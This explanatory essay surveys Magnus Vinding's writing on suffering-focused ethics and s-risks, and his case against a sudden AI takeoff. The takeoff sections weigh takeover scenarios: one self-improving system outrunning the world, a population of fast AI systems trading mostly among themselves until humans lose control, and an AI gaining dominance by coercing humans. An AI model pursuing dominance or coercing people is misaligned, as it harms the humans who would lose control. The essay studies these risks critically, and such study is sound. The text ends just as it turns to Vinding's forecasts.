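# Magnus Vinding's blog: suffering-focused ethics, s-risks and doubts about a sudden AI takeoff

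## What is the blog, and what moral view does it rest on?

Magnus Vinding writes about ethics, with a focus on reducing extreme suffering in humans and other animals. He founded the Center for Reducing Suffering with Tobias Baumann, and he writes a blog under his own name. The blog covers ethics, artificial intelligence, economic growth and consciousness, and since 2023 also aliens and UFOs. Vinding also posts many of the essays on the Effective Altruism Forum (the EA Forum), the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with limited time and money. Critics often answer him there.

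Vinding's books draw on his essays. Parts of *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020) had first appeared elsewhere, and he published an ebook on UFOs in 2024 after writing several Forum posts about them. *Suffering-Focused Ethics* is the first in a series of three books and covers the moral foundations. *Reasoned Politics* (2022) covers the political side, and his latest book, *Compassionate Purpose* (May 2026), covers the personal side. He makes his case against a sudden AI takeoff in a separate book, *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016, revised 2024).

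Vinding used to be a classical utilitarian, someone who holds that happiness and suffering matter equally and that we should maximise happiness minus suffering. He says he dismissed suffering-focused arguments at the time, mainly because he avoided thinking about how bad suffering can get.

### Suffering-focused ethics and s-risks

Suffering-focused ethics is an umbrella term for moral views that give special priority to reducing suffering. It covers negative utilitarianism, on which an action is right if and only if it minimises suffering, and views that allow for duties or the value of happiness but put reducing suffering first in practice. Vinding likes the term because it lets people who disagree about theory work together. By suffering he means an overall bad state of feeling at a given moment, so a runner's aching legs don't count if the runner feels good overall at the time.

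An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far larger than any on Earth so far. Vinding cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that the reachable universe could sustain at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life, and about 10⁶⁰ if minds can also run on other material. Even if 99.999999 percent of 10³² people lived extremely happy lives, the remaining one in a hundred million would be 10²⁴ people in extreme suffering, more than Earth could physically hold. Vinding thinks people should settle whether anything could justify creating such a world before anyone creates it.

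### The case for putting suffering first

In his best-known style of argument, Vinding asks readers what they would accept for themselves. Suppose someone offers you ten years of maximal bliss, but you must also endure some period of the very worst suffering. If you decline, you spend the time in a neutral, untroubled state. How long a period of suffering would you accept?

Vinding thinks many people would refuse outright to endure the greatest suffering in exchange for ten years of the greatest happiness. Some might accept an hour of suffering, and the most willing might accept a full day, which is still 3,650 days of happiness for one day of suffering. Hardly anyone would accept ten years of suffering for ten years of happiness. If the best and worst states were equal and opposite, people should be indifferent to an even swap, so Vinding concludes that the worst suffering is worse, by orders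 of magnitude, than the best happiness is good.

The figures are his guesses about what people would say. He replies to those who would take the deal that they are judging from the outside. People in the worst states have often judged that no later good could make up for them, and a state that still felt worth it would, almost by definition, not be among the worst. But if the worst suffering is defined as the kind its victims find beyond compensation, then it is true by definition that they find it so, and we still need a reason to treat their judgment as final.

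The book describes several other asymmetries. Suffering is easier to cause than happiness, since one fall can lead to a lifetime of chronic pain but no single event can guarantee a lifetime of pleasure. People also agree more easily on what to prevent than on what to promote. And suffering is urgent in a way that missing happiness is not. We rush an ambulance to someone in agony, but nobody would rush to give contented people pills that lift them to ecstasy.

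The point about ease doesn't depend on a particular moral theory. A classical utilitarian can accept it as a fact about where effort does the most good, and Vinding quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, a critic of negative utilitarianism, conceding roughly this. The point about urgency is a different kind of claim, because it concerns what is worth doing even when the effort required is equal.

Vinding then considers a view of happiness that the philosopher Lukas Gloor calls tranquilism. On this view, an experience is bad to the extent that it contains a craving for change, and any state without such a craving is already as good as a state can be. Bliss, quiet contentment and non-existence are therefore equally good, and what feels like a rise from neutral to positive is relief from hunger, boredom or loneliness that we had stopped noticing. A milder version allows that joy is better than contentment,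 but never by enough to outweigh suffering. Vinding shows how to express this in numbers. States of suffering get negative real numbers, and states of happiness get infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Happy states can then be ranked against each other, but no finite number of them can cancel any amount of suffering.

A reader who finds all this too strange can still accept the next argument, about what we may do to others. Vinding's example is torturing one person on television for the enjoyment of billions. If happiness can always outweigh suffering, some audience is large enough to make this a duty. In case our reaction is to the sadism, he then considers torturing one person to prevent many others from suffering worse torture, which most of us find at least arguable. He also relies on Derek Parfit's "compensation principle", on which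 a benefit to someone already well off can't make up for another person's burden. The principle still lets you accept pain for pleasure within your own life.

From there he reaches the principle he calls sympathy for intense suffering. On this principle, our first priority should be to minimise moments of suffering that the sufferer finds unbearable, in that they cannot consent to them however hard they try, and that the sufferer judges no positive good could outweigh. Vinding acknowledges that someone in rapture might judge, just as sincerely, that their joy outweighs any agony, which would contradict the sufferer's judgment. He doubts that such raptures exist, and where judgments conflict he sides with whoever is worst off. I think most people would sympathise with that, but it is a choice of whom to believe, and the rest of the principle depends on it.

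### The dispute with MacAskill

In August 2022, Vinding responded to William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, the most prominent book in effective altruism that year. In *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, Vinding (2022) defended the Asymmetry, the view that creating a miserable life makes the world worse but creating a happy life does not in itself make it better. MacAskill had written that any argument that creating a miserable life is bad would also be a good argument that creating a flourishing life is good. Vinding answered that many arguments work in only one direction, such as the argument that suffering is a problem for the person who has it, while nobody misses the pleasure of a person who never exists.

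His larger complaint was that MacAskill's chapter didn't address whether happy lives, even if they are good, can make up for terrible ones. The chapter discussed the Repugnant Conclusion, on which a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one. Vinding thought the *Very* Repugnant Conclusion, on which the vast population also makes up for any number of hellish lives, mattered more because a large future will almost certainly contain some hellish lives.

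The post drew 117 comments. The philosopher Michael Plant objected that Vinding had merely restated the Asymmetry, and asked why we have reason to prevent what is bad but none to bring about what is good. Vinding replied that ethics, on one plausible understanding, is about solving problems. He repeated his examples of the ambulance and the pills, and said they lose their force when reversed. He granted that some readers may not share the starting intuition, and for them Plant's question remains unanswered.

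Some of Vinding's views are lexical, meaning that any amount of one thing outranks any amount of another. MacAskill also replied, arguing that anyone with such a view must prefer removing a one in a trillion trillion trillion chance of one life of suffering to guaranteeing a trillion lives of bliss. Vinding wanted to keep puzzles about tiny probabilities apart from questions of value. He said that preventing torture that is certain to happen does seem better than creating any number of blissful lives. That is a fair answer about value, but anyone who wants to act on a lexical view also needs an answer about risk, because every real choice carries some small chance of extreme suffering. MacAskill conceded that there are ways around the problem but said they run into other issues.

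Another commenter, sympathetic to the idea of being "a friend to all", asked why an impartial person would ignore the many beings who would passionately want to exist. A defender of Vinding's side answered that nobody is desperate to exist in a world where they don't. The commenter was considering the gratitude people feel in a world where they live, while the defender was pointing out that if they never exist, no one is there to complain.

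The surveys gave neither side much support. Vinding had cited work by Lucius Caviola and colleagues (2022), in which participants wanted at least three happy people for every unhappy one before they judged a population better than none. In a pilot with 172 people, who imagined pushing a button to create a new world, the median ratio was 100 to 1. One of the researchers then warned in the comments that wording strongly affected the answers. When the question compared the very best bliss with the very worst suffering, participants wanted about 72 percent of people in bliss, or roughly 2.6 to 1. That is far below 3,650 to 1, yet Vinding holds that trades between people are harder to justify than trades within a life, so the ratio should be higher. However, in a separate survey of 99 people, about 45 percent would not accept one minute of extreme suffering for any amount of happiness.

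### Would an empty world be better?

A standard objection to suffering-focused views is that they favour a world with nobody in it. One commenter argued that if no life contains anything positive, killing everyone would destroy nothing of value.

Vinding gave four reasons why this doesn't follow. People prefer not to die, and thwarting that preference can be bad even if creating and satisfying new preferences adds nothing. Death may be a harm in its own right. Acts of killing may themselves make the world worse. And we may have duties not to kill, whatever the consequences. He added that a similar objection applies to classical utilitarianism, which would in theory allow someone to kill everybody, and to use torture as well, if enough happier beings took their place. The critic accepted part of this and narrowed the charge to views on which only experiences matter. Vinding replied that those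 views still have strong practical reasons to favor cooperation and nonviolence.

The replies deal with killing and leave open how to rank a world that was empty from the start. The stricter views in his book do imply that such a world is better than any world containing suffering. Vinding responds to the charge of bleakness by saying that, on these views, most of the universe is also already free of problems. A reader can reject the stricter views' ranking and still accept his main practical claim, since one can give priority to suffering without believing that nothing else counts.

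Vinding often answers critics at length. His *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* (2022) responds to a well-known essay, and the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) collects further replies, including some to the philosophers Johan Gustafsson, Richard Chappell and Andreas Mogensen.

### Acting without knowing the long run

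All of this assumes that we can tell which actions reduce suffering. Long-term cluelessness is the claim that we have no idea which actions make the long-term future better or worse. Anthony DiGiovanni has argued that we understand the distant consequences of our actions too coarsely to rank those actions by expected value, and that this undermines the case for working on effective altruist causes.

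Vinding accepts that the uncertainty is enormous but is not convinced that it is total. In two essays from June and August 2025, he sets that doubt aside and asks what would follow if DiGiovanni were right.

The first essay starts with a hypothetical person who cares only about consequences but isn't sure which ones count. This person gives 95 percent credence to an unrestricted view, on which all consequences count, everywhere and forever, and 5 percent to a "scope-adjusted" view, on which the consequences that count are roughly those we can realistically estimate and influence. If we are clueless about the total consequences of our actions, the unrestricted view gives no advice. The scope-adjusted view still does, because it leaves out whatever we are clueless about. The person has reason to follow that advice because the unrestricted view doesn't oppose it, and this would hold even if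 the split were 99.9 to 0.1.

To justify giving the narrower view some credence, Vinding appeals to the principle that "ought" implies "can": if we can't steer the far future, we can hardly have a duty to steer it. He also notes that nearly everyone would help a person in agony beside them without first working out the effects over a million years. Some people already divide their efforts this way. Brian Tomasik, another writer on reducing suffering, devotes at least 40 percent of his resources to the short term.

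Vinding uses two toy models to illustrate what a limited scope might look like. In the first, the population grows in a straight line while an exponential discount of somewhat less than 1 percent a year shrinks the weight of later years, and 99 percent of the value we can influence falls within about 700 years. In the second, the population grows with the cube of time, as it might if settlers spread outward from Earth in all directions. With a discount rate of about 0.1 percent a year or less, virtually all the value falls within 10,000 years. The horizon depends mostly on the discount rate, and Vinding doesn't derive either rate from evidence about how far ahead people can predict.

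The argument also depends on how we combine the two views. Suppose that on the unrestricted view the difference between two actions could lie anywhere from −L to +L, with no reason to favour any part of that range, while on the scope-adjusted view the first action is better by d. If we weight the views at 95 and 5 percent and add them, the total runs from 0.05d − 0.95L to 0.05d + 0.95L. The whole range is positive only if d is more than 19 times L. Since L covers the whole future and d only a small part of it, the sum doesn't show which action is better. Vinding's conclusion follows if we count recommendations instead of amounts of value, because a view without a recommendation then has no effect. He relies on something like that rule without defending it in detail.

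Vinding's essay changes the subject more than it rebuts DiGiovanni. DiGiovanni's argument is aimed at people who count all consequences impartially, and Vinding concedes that such people get no guidance. He defends only a reason to reduce suffering within reach. That reason fits work for farmed animals well, but it fits his concern with s-risks less well, because most of the 10³² people in his example would live long after a 700-year horizon.

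Vinding's August essay, *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, adds a fallback for anyone who finds no guidance in consequences of any kind. Vinding imagines a general whose soldiers are torturing people on a large scale and who could stop them at once. A compassionate person would give the order, whatever happens over the next million years. Effectiveness can also count as a virtue, since a compassionate and principled person who could save either 10 or 1,000 chickens from being boiled alive would save the 1,000. DiGiovanni himself thinks cluelessness is a reason to move towards such approaches, so the two are closer here than their starting points suggest. But the difficulty returns if the virtue is *impartial* compassion, because knowing whether an act shows equal concern for everyone, including people in the far future, would require the knowledge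 that cluelessness rules out.

### Reception

The MacAskill critique has far more points on the EA Forum than the rest of Vinding's ethical writing. By May 2026, Vinding's profile there showed 225 points for it. The post announcing *Suffering-Focused Ethics* had 111 points and 20 comments, and the one for *Reasoned Politics* had 99 points and 9 comments. The cluelessness essays got 46 and 25 points and four comments between them, so Forum users have done little to test their weak spots. Points measure interest within one community, and a commenter under the MacAskill critique suspected that some readers vote for conclusions they like.

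*Compassionate Purpose* had 87 points and 5 comments within weeks of its release. The book applies self-help to the aim of reducing extreme suffering, with advice on motivation, habits and self-compassion. Its jacket carries praise from the psychologist Steven Hayes and from Peter Singer, who writes that it may change the reader's life. These endorsements don't assess the book's arguments as a review would, and Singer's doesn't show that he shares its underlying theory. In 1980 he wrote that creating preferences and then satisfying them gains us nothing, a line Vinding quotes with approval, but he has since become a hedonistic utilitarian.

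## Why does he doubt that one AI system could suddenly take off?

Many people who worry about AI expect a hard takeoff, nicknamed FOOM, in which one system improves itself so fast that it soon overtakes the rest of the world. Vinding thinks this is unlikely and has argued against it since the first edition of *Reflections on Intelligence* in 2016.

### The argument for FOOM

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic version of the argument for a sudden takeoff in the 1960s. He argued that a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity could also design better machines than we can, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. Its successor could then design a better one still. Once AI does the designing, every improvement also improves the designer, whereas human designers stay about as clever as they were.

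*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an analysis of the mathematics of self-improving AI, describes a model that Ray Solomonoff, another early AI researcher, published in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles in two years, and AIs running on those computers then take over the work of making them faster. The AIs think twice as fast after the first doubling, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, when the model gives infinite speed. Defenders of such models expect something to stop the process before then, but computing speed could already be very far above where it started.

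FOOM combines the claim that progress becomes extremely fast with the claim that a single system pulls ahead of everyone else. Some of the people Vinding draws on accept the first claim but reject the second.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Vinding's main complaint is that people use the word "intelligence" for two things. Intelligence 1, as he calls it, is individual cognitive ability, the sort of thing IQ tests measure. Intelligence 2 is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, which is close to how the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter summed up some 70 existing definitions. Intelligence 1 is part of Intelligence 2, but achieving a goal such as sending a spaceship to the moon also takes factories, fuel and many people.

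To show the difference, Vinding imagines that we all wake up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Our cars would drive no faster and our power plants would produce no more energy. We might improve them sooner, but many machines already reach a good fraction of the efficiency that physics allows.

The distinction shows that careless versions of the FOOM argument skip a step when they move from "better at thinking" to "better at everything". It doesn't show how large that step is, so a careful defender can accept the distinction and still hold that much better thinking would soon produce much better tools.

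Vinding therefore sets out two models at opposite ends of a spectrum, which differ on three questions.

| Question | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| How much of our ability to achieve goals is individual cognition? | A very large part | A rather modest part |
| How much do human minds hold back economic and technological growth? | They are by far the main bottleneck | They are one significant bottleneck among many |
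| How suddenly will machines pass the human abilities that matter most for growth? | Perhaps within months or weeks | Over many decades or even centuries |

Under Model 1, growth explodes once AI surpasses humans at enough cognitive tasks. Under Model 2, growth roughly follows existing trends, because manufacturing, energy and much else still hold it back. Vinding favours Model 2 without ruling out Model 1. He thinks there is a less than 20 percent chance that self-improving AI will make the world economy double in under a year.

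He places Good, Solomonoff, Bostrom, the novelist Vernor Vinge, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the researcher Anna Salamon in the first camp. The second includes the software engineer Ramez Naam, the physicist Theodore Modis, the economist Bryan Caplan, the AI researcher François Chollet, and the writers Max More and Tim Tyler. The economist Robin Hanson and the technologist Eric Drexler fit neither camp because they expect many AI systems to develop together, as in Model 2, but also think AI is likely to make growth explosively fast, as in Model 1.

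A commenter on the EA Forum argued that someone could give Model 2's answers to all three questions and still expect an explosion. The human workforce is hard to expand quickly because each worker takes about twenty years to raise and train, and extra money does little to speed that up. If AI and robots could match humans at the work that matters for growth, factories could produce new workers in days. Vinding replied that machines have been taking over such work for decades, yet growth has slowed.

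That is some evidence against the commenter, but Vinding's own reasoning about bottlenecks weakens it. If many things hold growth back at once, automating part of what humans do should have a limited effect while the rest still needs humans. We should therefore expect decades of partial automation without an explosion even if full automation would cause one.

### Machines already improve machines

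In *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from *Reflections on Intelligence*, Vinding argues that AI designing AI would be less of a break with the past than it sounds, because the latest tools have always helped to build the next ones. Engineers already rely on software for calculations that no human could do, so superhuman abilities already help to build superhuman machines.

His main example comes from Naam, who in 2010 described the chipmaker Intel as a superintelligence that improves itself. Intel's engineers use computers to design chips. Faster chips make those computers faster, so they can run better simulations and do more of the design work, which makes the next chips better still. Despite this feedback loop, Intel's growth slowed as the company got bigger. Naam concludes that positive feedback doesn't always lead to runaway growth, because other forces counteract it. Vinding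 adds that even a company like Intel is a small part of the world economy and depends entirely on the rest of it.

But Intel's loop always included people, who didn't get faster as the chips did. The case shows that self-improvement can stay gradual when one essential part improves slowly. Someone who believes in FOOM would agree and say that the humans were the slow part.

Even if human programmers are the main bottleneck, Vinding argues, suddenly having a million times as many agents writing software would speed up progress only until it ran into the next limits, such as hardware production and energy supply. Improving those means improving the whole economy, which nearly all humans and machines are already working on. He therefore sees the question of an intelligence explosion as basically a question of whether the whole economy can grow explosively.

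This is a strong argument against unlimited growth from software alone, but it doesn't settle how far AI could get before hardware and energy limits stopped it. Better algorithms get more work out of existing chips, so AI could improve a great deal before anyone had to build a new factory.

### Chimps, humans and chess

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding rejects as deceptive the common claim that advanced AI will be to humans as humans are to chimpanzees. The largest differences between us and chimps, he argues, come from two steps that can only happen once. One is symbolic language, which took us from having no theories at all to having physics and biology. The other is cumulative technology, where each generation builds on the inventions of the last. A future AI could have far better theories and tools than ours, but it couldn't repeat these steps because humans have already taken them.

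Vinding also stresses that these steps took thousands of years and happened largely through culture, as people learned from one another. Early humans presumably had much the same potential to learn mathematics as we do, but they had nobody to teach them. If we attribute the whole difference to bigger brains, we will expect too much from a better "brain" in a single machine.

He uses the same point to argue that future AI won't be incomprehensible to us. Chimps have no concept of politics, but we can already calculate how much computing a machine the size of a solar system could do and how long its signals would take to reach another star. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks we can say nothing about such minds, but it gives us less reason to think we could compete with them, since a person can understand exactly how chess works and still lose every game to a computer.

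Vinding also uses chess to test how wide the range of human ability is. On one popular scale of intelligence, rats score 30, chimps 60, the average human 98 and Einstein 100, with future AI hundreds of points higher. If that scale were right, a machine that reached the level of an average person would pass Einstein almost at once.

Chess is one of Vinding's reasons for doubting a sudden takeoff. Elo ratings predict results from the difference between two players' scores. A beginner has about 300 points, an expert 2000 to 2199, and Magnus Carlsen's record is 2882. Vinding cites estimates that the best possible player would have around 3600. Carlsen is therefore about 2,600 points above a beginner but only about 700 below the estimated ceiling. Computers needed more than four decades, and a millionfold increase in computing power, to get from beating novices in the 1950s to beating the world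 champion in 1997.

In the standard Elo formula, the weaker player's expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)), where D is the rating difference, a win counts as one point and a draw as half. With a difference of 718, that is about 0.016, so Carlsen could expect about 1.6 points from 100 games against the perfect player, or roughly three draws and 97 losses.

The ceiling of 3600 now looks too low. Stockfish, the leading chess program, has since passed that figure on lists such as CCRL, which rate programs by their games against one another. Those ratings don't translate exactly into human ones, because the programs on the lists don't play humans. A higher ceiling wouldn't change Vinding's conclusion much, since even at 4000 Carlsen would still be closer to perfect play than to a beginner.

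The choice of scale matters more. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that Elo is logarithmic. The underlying measure of strength is defined so that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. If a beginner has a strength of 1, Carlsen has about 2.9 million and a player at the 3600 ceiling has about 180 million. On this scale, the gap between Carlsen and the ceiling is about 60 times the gap between the beginner and Carlsen. Which gap is bigger depends on the scale, and nobody has shown which scale is right for intelligence.

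Vinding grants that chess is a limited game. It has fixed rules, and strong players can often hold a draw, which limits how far anyone can pull ahead. Nobody knows of a similar limit on science or strategy close to the human level. Progress also doesn't always take decades. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess within 24 hours, starting from only the rules. Vinding answers that those hours followed decades of work on hardware and algorithms, and that AlphaZero drew 72 of its 100 games against an older version of Stockfish. The chess example is evidence against the idea that all human ability fits into a narrow band, but it doesn't show how quickly AI would cross the human range in research.

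### Are we biased towards FOOM?

Vinding suspects that two biases make FOOM seem more likely than it is. The first comes from our evolutionary past. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argues that our ancestors lived in egalitarian tribes that banded together against anyone who tried to dominate them. Our minds may therefore be especially alert to a single upstart who could seize power, and an AI that takes over the world fits that description.

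The second is cultural. Joseph Henrich, who studies cultural evolution, argues that Westerners overrate the influence of individuals and tell the history of technology as a series of heroic inventors. But several people often make the same invention at about the same time, and each adds a small piece to a much longer process. Someone raised on stories of heroic inventors may find it natural to imagine a single AI system gaining power through its own inventions.

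Vinding says that the two biases, if real, give us reason to be somewhat more sceptical of FOOM and to re-examine our beliefs, but not to dismiss it. Even that modest conclusion needs evidence he doesn't supply. If Western individualism inflates belief in FOOM, people in East Asia should find it less plausible, which a survey could check. Other biases push the other way, such as assuming that tomorrow will be much like today. And if our ancestors evolved to watch for upstarts, it was presumably because upstarts sometimes succeeded.

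### Could many AI systems take off together?

Kaj Sotala reviewed *Reflections on Intelligence* in *Disjunctive AI scenarios* (2017). He called it the most eloquent and compelling statement so far of a case that Hanson and the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall had made before, but he thought AI progress had weakened one of the book's main arguments.

Vinding argued that an AI would do better to cooperate with human society than to attack it, because an economy depends on so much know-how that nobody has written down. Workers on an oil rig, for example, know which knobs to turn, and much of that knowledge comes only from trial and error. Sotala replied that such knowledge is mostly pattern recognition, which AI was rapidly getting good at, and that companies would have an incentive to install sensors and reorganise their work so that AI could learn what it lacked. Amazon's warehouses, for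 example, already stored goods in an order that made little sense to humans, while software told the workers where to go.

Sotala then described a takeoff that doesn't need a single dominant system. AI systems might at first gain most by trading with humans. But a digital mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a human would experience an hour of human work as about six weeks, so it would rather hire another digital mind. As their numbers grew, AI systems might trade almost entirely with each other and have little use for humans. Hall had imagined such a community growing from the equivalent of 30,000 humans to about 5 billion in a decade, doubling roughly every seven months.

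Most of Vinding's points about culture and cooperation apply to AI systems too. If humans became powerful by pooling what they know, a large population of fast machines could do the same. He may be right that no single system will take over, but humans could still lose control to a group of them.

One commenter on the review pointed out that manufacturing and transport are slow, which should at least rule out a takeoff within minutes or days. But another, Vadim Kosoy, argued that a single AI could be more capable than all of humanity, because a society's abilities grow much more slowly than its population and people lose a lot of effort to communication and coordination. Kosoy added that an AI would start with everything humanity had already learned.

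*Tool use and intelligence*, a conversation Baumann published with Lukas Gloor, covers a similar dispute. It began with the claim that intelligence is our only advantage over lions. Baumann replied that the advantage comes from weapons, which took thousands of years of cultural evolution to develop, and that a human without technology no more rules the Earth than a lion does. Vinding makes the same point in his book about a tribe of thirty humans and a tribe of thirty chimps.

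Gloor pointed out that early humans had driven large animals to extinction on several continents. This is a good counterexample because they did so long before they had writing or cities, though they did have weapons and shared skills. Gloor mainly argued that intelligence is more useful in some environments than in others. A superintelligence in the Stone Age might run out of electricity before it achieved anything. Today it would find computers, factories and written knowledge everywhere, and in a hundred years it would find more. Chimps can't use most of these things however many we give them, so a species seems to need a certain level of ability to benefit from culture. Gloor suggested that there might be a similar threshold for AI that improves itself.

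In his *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"* (2017), Vinding rejected the idea of a single threshold. He sees abilities as a large collection of tools, with "no 'special intelligence thing'" behind them. He compared intelligence to a country's GDP, a useful number that sums up many different things but that nobody expects to explode once it reaches a certain level. When Gloor cited the mathematician John von Neumann as proof of what exceptional intelligence can do, Vinding answered that von Neumann's gifts would have been poorly suited to taking over the world.

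He also gave three reasons why technological progress might make a quick takeover harder. Everyone else would be more capable too, an AI would have more technology to master, and society would know more about the dangers. The first reason is the most important. It holds if humans and many rival AI systems all benefit from the new technology, because a newcomer then has little advantage, but Gloor's worry still applies if one AI can use the technology much better than anyone else.

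Baumann took a position between the two. He expected machines to become superhuman in one area after another rather than all at once, which would make FOOM unlikely. But he gave a "decent probability" to a smarter-than-human AI achieving dominance, perhaps by coercing humans into doing what it couldn't do itself.

### How much would bottlenecks slow things down?

Vinding's *A Contra AI FOOM Reading List* (2017), last updated in November 2023, collects arguments against a hard takeoff. He noticed that believers had written well-known books, such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, while sceptics mostly wrote an essay or two and moved on to subjects they thought more important. Hanson alone has nearly 40 entries. The other writers include economists and AI researchers such as Rodney Brooks and Paul Christiano. Vinding warns that he doesn't agree with everything on the list, and that some of the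 writers only think other scenarios are more likely. The EA Forum's entry on AI risk skepticism (2020) has recommended the list since July 2022.

The list includes *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) by the philosopher David Thorstad, a useful comparison because its argument doesn't depend on Vinding's doubts about the concept of intelligence. Thorstad grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he disputes the claimed rate of growth. In one of Bostrom's models, an AI doubles its intelligence in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad thinks a claim like that needs extraordinary evidence.

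He gives several reasons to expect a slowdown. Good ideas get harder to find once the easy ones have been found. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Physical limits also slow progress. Large increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The point about logarithms weakens the evidence from chess and Go, where researchers measure progress in Elo, but it doesn't apply in the same way to the other three.

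Recent models of an intelligence explosion already allow for ideas getting harder to find. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* sets out one by Davidson and colleagues (2026), in which A is the efficiency of AI software and C is the computing power available for research. More efficient software lets more AI researchers run on the same chips. The growth rate of A is proportional to C^λ × A^(λ−β), where λ measures how much additional researchers contribute after accounting for duplicated work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Without new chips, growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if β is larger.

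This answers part of Vinding's argument about a million programmers, because a shortage of hardware wouldn't necessarily stop the acceleration at the start. But the equation counts computing power only as a way to run more researchers, with no separate term for the computing power their experiments use, which could also be a bottleneck.

The same analysis gives Vinding some support. Growth can reach infinity in a finite time, as in Solomonoff's model, only if the time needed for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero. That can't happen if training a new model always takes at least a week. But growth could still be faster than exponential, so a minimum time for each round doesn't rule out a very fast takeoff.

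*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a more recent defence, predicts much less than infinite progress. It argues that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. This doesn't require one system to pull ahead of the others, so Vinding's arguments against a lone AI don't apply to it, but his argument about bottlenecks does.

We can use Thorstad's version of that argument to put rough numbers on the disagreement. If nine-tenths of a process can become almost instant and the last tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Fitting a century of progress into five years would mean going twenty times faster, so the parts that can't speed up could make up at most 5 percent of the time the work takes today. If they made up 10 percent, the century of progress would take at least ten years, which is too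 slow for this forecast but still far faster than anything Vinding expects on Model 2.

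## Do the data on growth and AI progress support him?

Vinding's main evidence for Model 2, in which human thinking is one bottleneck among many, comes from economic statistics. Computers have calculated far better than people since about 1950, and they have since overtaken us at many other tasks that matter to science and industry. Growth has slowed as machines have taken over more of the work. Vinding argues that it should have sped up if human thinking were the main thing holding it back.

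### The slowdown since the 1960s

The world economy grew by an average of more than 5 percent a year in the 1960s and about 3 percent a year in the 2010s. An economy doubles in about 13 years at 5.5 percent annual growth and in about 23 years at 3 percent.

Vinding thinks the slowdown is more striking if we count doublings instead of years. The world economy has doubled about three times since 1960, yet it now grows more slowly than it did then. By the economist Brad DeLong's estimates, three doublings had always brought a higher growth rate before. For example, the economy doubled about three times between 600 BC and 1715, and then came the Industrial Revolution. Hanson sees this long record as a series of ever faster eras and expects another, but Vinding answers that the latest three doublings break the pattern.

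Estimates of ancient GDP are very rough, but Vinding's point doesn't depend on their being exact. When the economy took two thousand years to double three times, people had plenty of time to get better at growing it.

He calls the slowdown weak evidence, which seems right because it has happened only once and part of the explanation might not apply to an economy run by AI. World population growth fell from about 2 percent a year in the 1960s to about 1.2 percent in the 2010s, which directly accounts for less than half of the slowdown. To explain the rest, Vinding points out that innovation has become harder. In the United States, growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) has gradually slowed for decades, although the number of researchers has risen roughly exponentially. The economist Robert Gordon argues that many of the great innovations of 1870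 to 1970 could happen only once. For example, messages can't travel around the Earth any faster once they move at the speed of light.

Vinding also cites long-range projections by economists, most of which show growth continuing to decline. Few economists expect explosive growth. But forecasters who extend past trends rarely predict a break in them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

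### Supercomputers and physical limits

The same slowdown appears in a ranking of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. The machine in 500th place improved exponentially from the early 1990s until 2010, and the fastest machine did so until about 2013. Both then fell behind the trend. By the time Vinding wrote his essay on growth, all 500 machines together had less computing power than the fastest one alone would have had if the old trend had continued. He thinks we should expect this as Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, comes to an end. He also argues that progress in software has mostly followed progress in hardware.

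But this ranking has become a poor guide to AI. It includes only machines that their owners submit, and the companies that train the largest AI models mostly don't submit theirs. It is also based on speed at high-precision arithmetic, while AI chips get much of their speed from using less precision. The slowdown is real for scientific computing, but it is weak evidence of how much computing power AI companies have.

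Vinding also points to limits on further gains in energy and machinery. Electric motors and pumps are already about 90 percent efficient, and the best solar panels convert more than 40 percent of the light they receive. Solar cells have become more than forty times as efficient since the late 1800s, but their efficiency can now at most roughly double. Energy use has historically grown in step with GDP, so an explosion in GDP would probably require an explosion in energy production too, which better software can't provide without new power plants.

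A commenter on the EA Forum called these examples "seriously cherry picked". When it is 10°C colder outside than inside, an ideal heat pump could deliver about 30 units of heat per unit of electricity, while today's deliver about four. Crops turn roughly 0.1 percent of sunlight into food, and breaking up rock is about 1 percent efficient. Ordinary computing could become around 100,000 times more efficient. Vinding replied that he had never meant his examples to represent all technologies. That concession matters because an economy can grow through whichever technologies still have room to improve.

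He also cites an estimate, associated with the physicist Seth Lloyd, that information processing will reach the limits of physics in less than 250 years if it keeps growing at its current rate. This is a good argument that fast growth can't last for thousands of years, but it is almost no evidence about the coming decades. Doubling every two years for 250 years would make computers about 4 × 10³⁷ times more powerful, so an explosion could happen before they reached the limit.

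### What he predicted

People use "explosive growth" for very different growth rates. In a 2021 report, the researcher Tom Davidson used it for growth above 30 percent a year. At 30 percent, an economy doubles in about 2.6 years. An economy that doubled every two months would be 2⁶ = 64 times as large after a year, which is growth of 6,300 percent. If it doubled every week, it would grow by more than 400 quadrillion percent a year.

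Davidson put the probability of annual growth above 30 percent this century at more than 10 percent, but thought it more likely that by 2100 the economy would double only about every 50 years. Vinding's threshold is an economy that doubles in under a year, or growth above 100 percent, so the two forecasts are compatible. Growth could rise tenfold, to 30 percent, and transform the world without reaching Vinding's threshold.

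We can compare three of his forecasts with events. Two come from an appendix to his 2022 post on the two models. He added the appendix in March 2023 and last updated it in September 2024.

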